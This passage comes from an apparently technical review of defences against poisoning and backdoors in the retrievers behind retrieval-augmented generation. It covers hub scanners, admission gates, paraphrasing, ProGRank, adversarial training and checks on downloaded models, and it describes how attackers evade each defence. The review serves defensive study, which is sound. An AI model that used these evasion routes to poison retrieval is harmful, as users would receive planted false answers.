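Another filter measures the length of each passage's vector, which works against attacks that raise the dot product by lengthening the vector, such as the one by Zhong and colleagues. It did not detect Long and colleagues' passages either, because their vectors were of ordinary length. The filter also doesn't help with cosine scoring, where an attacker gains nothing from longer vectors.

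### Counting how often each passage ranks

A passage that ranks for hundreds of unrelated queries stands out even if its text is fluent. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each stored item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher ranks and closer matches. The scanner compares each count with the median item's, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. It also measures how evenly an item's hits are spread over different groups of queries, which helps distinguish a universal hub from, for example, a page about mortgages that gets nearly all its hits from questions about money.

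The researchers planted five or ten hubs in collections of about 5,000 items. In two image collections, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten hubs, and the top 20 included all of them. In a collection of financial texts, the top five items were the five hubs. However, these hubs were optimised vectors with no text behind them. Real text usually cannot reach such favourable positions, so a hub made of words would probably stand out less.

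Hubs for a single topic are harder to find. When ten of them were present alongside 15 harmless universal hubs, none of the ten was among the ten highest scorers. A scan restricted to queries on the right topic found all ten. An operator who does not know the topic has to scan every topic. The collection of food photographs has 101 categories, so ten alerts per category would mean checking up to a fifth of all items.

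To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages. No passage scored above 10, while planted hubs scored 13 to 17, so the researchers suggest investigating anything above 10. This threshold is doubtful because the hubs' scores come from small collections. The scan returns 200,000 results in total, which is about 40 per item in a collection of 5,000 but only 0.2 per passage in a collection of a million, so scores relative to the median may not be comparable between the two. The study did not test the scanner against attackers who know about it.

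Li and colleagues measured how deleting suspected hubs affects search, testing their filter against their own black-hole attack. The filter runs a small sample of stored vectors as queries and deletes any vector that appears in the results more than twice as often as the median, which is calculated only over vectors that appear at least once. The table gives the attacker's percentage share of the top ten places before and after filtering.

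| Collection | Invented vectors at centres of documents | Invented vectors at centres of public queries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 → 7.1 | 93.4 → 91.9 |
| MS MARCO | 54.9 → 1.5 | 39.0 → 17.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 → 1.6 | 81.5 → 68.1 |

Recall at 10 after filtering was 94.5% to 96.3%, so search presumably still returned about 19 of every 20 original results. The scan took up to seven hours with exact search but less than 17 seconds with an approximate index.

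The filter does poorly in the last column because it uses documents as test queries, while the attacker placed the vectors near real user queries. Testing with logged user queries should find these vectors more reliably. Habler and colleagues' scanner can use such logs, although they ran their main tests with samples of stored items and cluster centres.

An operator can transform all the vectors so that hubs are no longer central, instead of deleting the hubs. Li and colleagues tried three such methods.

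| Method | Attacker's share of the top ten | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Subtracting the average vector and rescaling | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub, which computes new embeddings | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Subtracting the average vector suppresses most of the attack because it removes the component that all the vectors share, which a central hub relies on. But genuine matches also depend partly on the original geometry, so recall falls by between a quarter and two fifths. Deleting a few suspect vectors lowers recall far less, but it works only if the test queries retrieve them.

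### Can screening on admission work?

An operator can also test each document before adding it, to keep hubs from reaching users. The test uses a set of sample queries, called sentinels, and rejects a document that would enter too large a share of their top-k lists. In August 2026, Pathak and Sharma argued that such screening cannot contain a group of documents that together take over the results for one query.

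1. A document written for one query does not have to be a hub. It enters few of the sentinels' results, so the gate admits it.
2. Each such document that beats the k-th score takes a place in the results, so k of them can take every place.
3. The operator can test a whole batch for documents that are suspiciously alike, but the attacker can spread their vectors further apart and still outrank the genuine results.
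4. If a test uses only the batch's vectors and the sentinels, the difference between the share of attacks it catches and the share of genuine batches it flags has an upper limit:

$$\text{recall}-\text{false-alarm rate}\;\le\;\text{TV}(A,B)$$

TV is the total variation distance between attack batches $A$ and genuine batches $B$. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The attacker can bring it close to 0 by making the batch look like a genuine upload on a niche topic.

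The gate therefore cannot catch many attacks without rejecting a similar share of genuine niche uploads. For example, with a distance of 0.03 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch at most 4% of attacks.

Pathak and Sharma tested the argument on 100,000 documents from four BEIR collections, with 5,570 sentinels and the retriever BGE-large. A vector identical to the target query passed the gate for 50.6% of 10,200 queries. For the others, a slightly shifted vector passed, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.986 to the query. Ten vectors took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places. Ten plain-English documents did equally well, and a language model then repeated their false claim for 88% of the targeted queries. Adding two tests on whole batches reduced the attacker's share to 4.5 of the top ten places. Stricter thresholds did not reduce it further, even when they flagged 10% of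 genuine batches.

The fourth step is a standard mathematical result. The fifth is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every feature of the vectors they could think of. It separated attacks perfectly from real batches on the same topic, including niche topics. It did no better than guessing only when the legitimate batches were ones they had constructed by moving the vectors of real documents to the kind of place where the attack operates. With a false-alarm rate of 1% overall, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the constructed batches. We can't tell from this experiment how often real uploads land in such places. The classifier's failure also doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might exist.

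The result also depends on how common such uploads are. The two false-alarm rates imply that the constructed batches made up at most about a quarter of the genuine stream. If they made up 0.5%, an operator could send every upload of this kind to a human reviewer, catch nearly all the attacks and keep false alarms below 1%. The whole burden would then fall on people who contribute niche material.

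A defender can also use information other than vectors and sentinels. The paper's abstract claims that the attack defeats every filter at admission, but the proof does not cover filters that read a document's text or check who uploaded it. In the test with a language model, all ten documents for a query repeated the query's wording and the same invented code, so a check for repeated claims should have caught them, at least until the attacker varied the wording. An operator could instead admit groups of similar documents only from vetted sources, but this gives up some of the openness that makes a public collection useful.

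Pathak and Sharma's own solution monitors retrieval after documents are admitted. Their detector flags a query when recent documents dominate its results and hardly any other query retrieves them. In a test with 300 attacked queries and 300 genuine new uploads, it caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a log of users' searches, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker can evade it by waiting until the documents are no longer recent, targeting a popular question, or sending queries to create the appearance of demand.

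### Rewriting the query

A backdoor triggered by grammar errors should stay inactive if the errors are removed from the query. Long and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each faulty query before the search. In their smaller WebQuestions collection, the share of queries with an attacker's passage in the top five fell from 6.59% to 0.10%, slightly below the 0.15% for clean queries. For the top 50, the share fell from 15.26% to 1.33%.

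They warn that a paraphrase may change the meaning of a query, but they do not report retrieval accuracy after paraphrasing. In the comparison of eight retrievers, paraphrasing clean queries lowered nDCG@10 by as much as a fifth on MS MARCO. The drop might be smaller for queries that contain errors, and their scores might even rise, because correcting an error can improve the match with the right passage. Paraphrasing also slows each search, because a language model has to rewrite the query first.

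Long and colleagues consider the defence impractical because developers would have to anticipate the attack. This is only partly true, since a developer can paraphrase every query without knowing the trigger. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the name of a politician or a company, so a backdoor tied to that name would still respond. Paraphrasing could even set off a backdoor triggered by unusual synonyms, one of the most effective versions of the grammar attack.

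### Reranking by stability

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, March 2026) reranks passages by how stable their match with the query is. It repeats the comparison 20 times while randomly switching off parts of the passage and the encoder. Each time, it calculates the gradient of the similarity score with respect to a small, fixed set of the retriever's weights. The gradients should stay similar for a genuine match, which should rest on many features, but an optimised passage may depend on a few word pieces, and its gradient then changes whenever one is missing.

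One of the method's two measures of stability is

$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\bigl\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\bigr\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

where $g_r$ is the gradient in run $r$ and $R$ is the number of runs. It equals 1 when all the gradients are identical. Suppose that a passage's gradient has a stable part, (1, 0), and a fragile part, (0, 3), that disappears in half of the runs. The average gradient is (1, 1.5), with a length of 1.80, the denominator is 2.35, and Rep is 0.77. The second measure, $\delta$, is roughly the relative deviation from the average gradient that only one run in ten exceeds. The new score is

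$$\tilde s=s-w\,\bigl(-\log\text{Rep}+P(\delta)\bigr)$$

The factor $w$ is meant to concentrate the penalty on high-scoring passages. As printed, though, it is a sigmoid of a difference between two cosine scores. These differences are small, so $w$ stays near one half for most passages.

The penalty $P$ can be very large compared with the scores. With the paper's settings, a 10% deviation lowers a passage's score by about 0.27, and a 20% deviation by about 0.69. In the example of the false support address, the first and fifth passages' scores differed by only 0.10. A small difference in stability between two genuine passages can therefore outweigh a clear difference in relevance.

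Yin and colleagues tested the method on three attacks that plant documents, and compared it with three other defences. GRADA also reranks the results, GMTP looks for words to which a language model assigns a low probability, and RAGuard repeatedly leaves out one passage and checks the effect. The second column shows the percentage of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer, averaged over attacks and question sets. The next three show answer quality without an attack, each on its own scale from 0 to 1.

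| Defence | Attacker's answer given | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 0.440 | 0.175 | 0.235 | – |
| GRADA | 5 | 0.251 | 0.150 | 0.251 | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 6 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 36 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.235 | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0 | 0.304 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 4.7 |

ProGRank stopped the attacks, and even attacks designed to evade it succeeded on only 2–3% of questions. But it lowered answer quality on HotpotQA by 31%, far more than the variation between runs. This may be because HotpotQA questions need several passages, so one wrongly demoted passage can spoil the answer. The apparent gain on Natural Questions is unreliable because its mean and standard deviation match those of just two runs, at 0.15 and 0.30. RAGuard was the only defence that left quality almost unchanged on all three datasets, but it stopped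 the fewest attacks and took about two minutes per query.

These tests used only 50 clean passages per query, so the protection and the loss of retrieval quality may both differ in a full collection. Yin and colleagues also did not test a backdoored retriever. A backdoor may raise the score of the attacker's passage by an amount that stays stable when words are removed, especially if the passage contains many errors. The method has a variant that scores passages with a substitute retriever when the real one is unavailable. A clean substitute would not raise the score in this way, so this variant might work better against a backdoor.

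### Changing the training

Adversarial training uses attack texts as wrong answers when training the retriever. In a preliminary experiment, Li, Lupart and colleagues took 7,000 MS MARCO pairs and, for each positive document, generated a nonsensical one with nearly the same vector. They then fine-tuned the retriever SimLM with the usual contrastive loss, using the generated documents as negatives. Across six data sets, attack success fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, which would reduce a success rate of 98% to about 90%. Average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002, so the training gave a little protection without reducing search quality. Generating the documents takes about two minutes each, or roughly 230 hours in total if done one at a time.

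The choice of negatives also affects triggers that an attacker has planted in the training pairs. Excluding poisoned passages from the negatives made Long and colleagues' backdoor much more effective, so a developer who suspects some passages should not remove them from the negatives while leaving them as positives. Judging by the toy model used earlier for the grammar trigger, it may be better to drop the suspect pairs and keep their passages as negatives for other queries. It may also help to add training queries with deliberate errors and pair them with well-written passages, so that the retriever learns not to match errors with errors. Long and colleagues tested neither idea.

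Some defences are designed for contrastive learning. *DIFT*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, looks for poisoned examples during training. Images with the same trigger form an unusually dense cluster in the embedding space, so at regular intervals the method measures each image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and selects the images with the shortest distances. It then compares these with ten known clean images from each class and keeps those that are far from every class. Once the selection stops changing between rounds, the method adds similar images to it. It then fine-tunes the model to push the suspected images apart and continues training on the rest.

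Zhu and colleagues report a large drop in backdoor success with little effect on accuracy, but they tested image encoders. A text retriever has no classes from which to pick ten clean examples. The cluster may also be much weaker. The patch in Carlini and Terzis's image attack drew photos tightly together, but a grammar trigger can succeed with a small bonus, such as the 0.07 needed to lift the false support address into the top five. Many genuine passages, such as near-copies of the same page, would form tighter clusters.

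### Checking a supplied model

An organisation that downloads a trained retriever cannot inspect the training pairs or choose the negatives. In that case, most of the defences above deal only with the texts that the backdoor promotes.

| Defence | Optimised or odd text | Trigger in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and norm filters | Catch unnatural text or long vectors | Miss natural passages that the trigger promotes |
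| Hub detection | Catches passages that rank widely | Works only if the sample queries contain the trigger |
| Paraphrasing | Not designed for it | Can remove an error trigger from the query but leaves the backdoor in place |
| ProGRank | Strong effect in small tests | Untested |
| Adversarial training | Small effect | Designed for planted text |
| DIFT | Not designed for it | Removes it during training, in image encoders |

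Provenance checks establish who published a model. A cryptographic signature can prove that nobody has altered the file since the publisher released it, which protects against tampered copies but not against a publisher who trained the model dishonestly. Requiring these checks leaves fewer models to choose from, and an organisation may have to give up a version adapted to its language or field.

An organisation can also run the same queries through the supplied retriever and one that it trusts, then examine the differences. If one query in 1,000 contains the trigger, a test needs about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If two retrievers without backdoors would disagree on the top result for 30% of queries, the few suspicious cases would be hidden among about 900 harmless ones. Counting how often each passage appears in only the supplied retriever's results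 would help if the backdoor promotes a single document, but would help less if it suppresses evidence by returning different useless passages each time. The organisation also has to encode its whole collection twice, once with each retriever.

Backdoor detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's weights or embeddings. They can find only the patterns they test for, and a malicious supplier can run the same detectors before publishing the model, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If a detector does find a backdoor, the backdoor must still be removed. Zhu and colleagues note that removing one from a finished model usually requires either expensive retraining or pruning, which deletes suspect weights and can make the model worse at its ordinary task.
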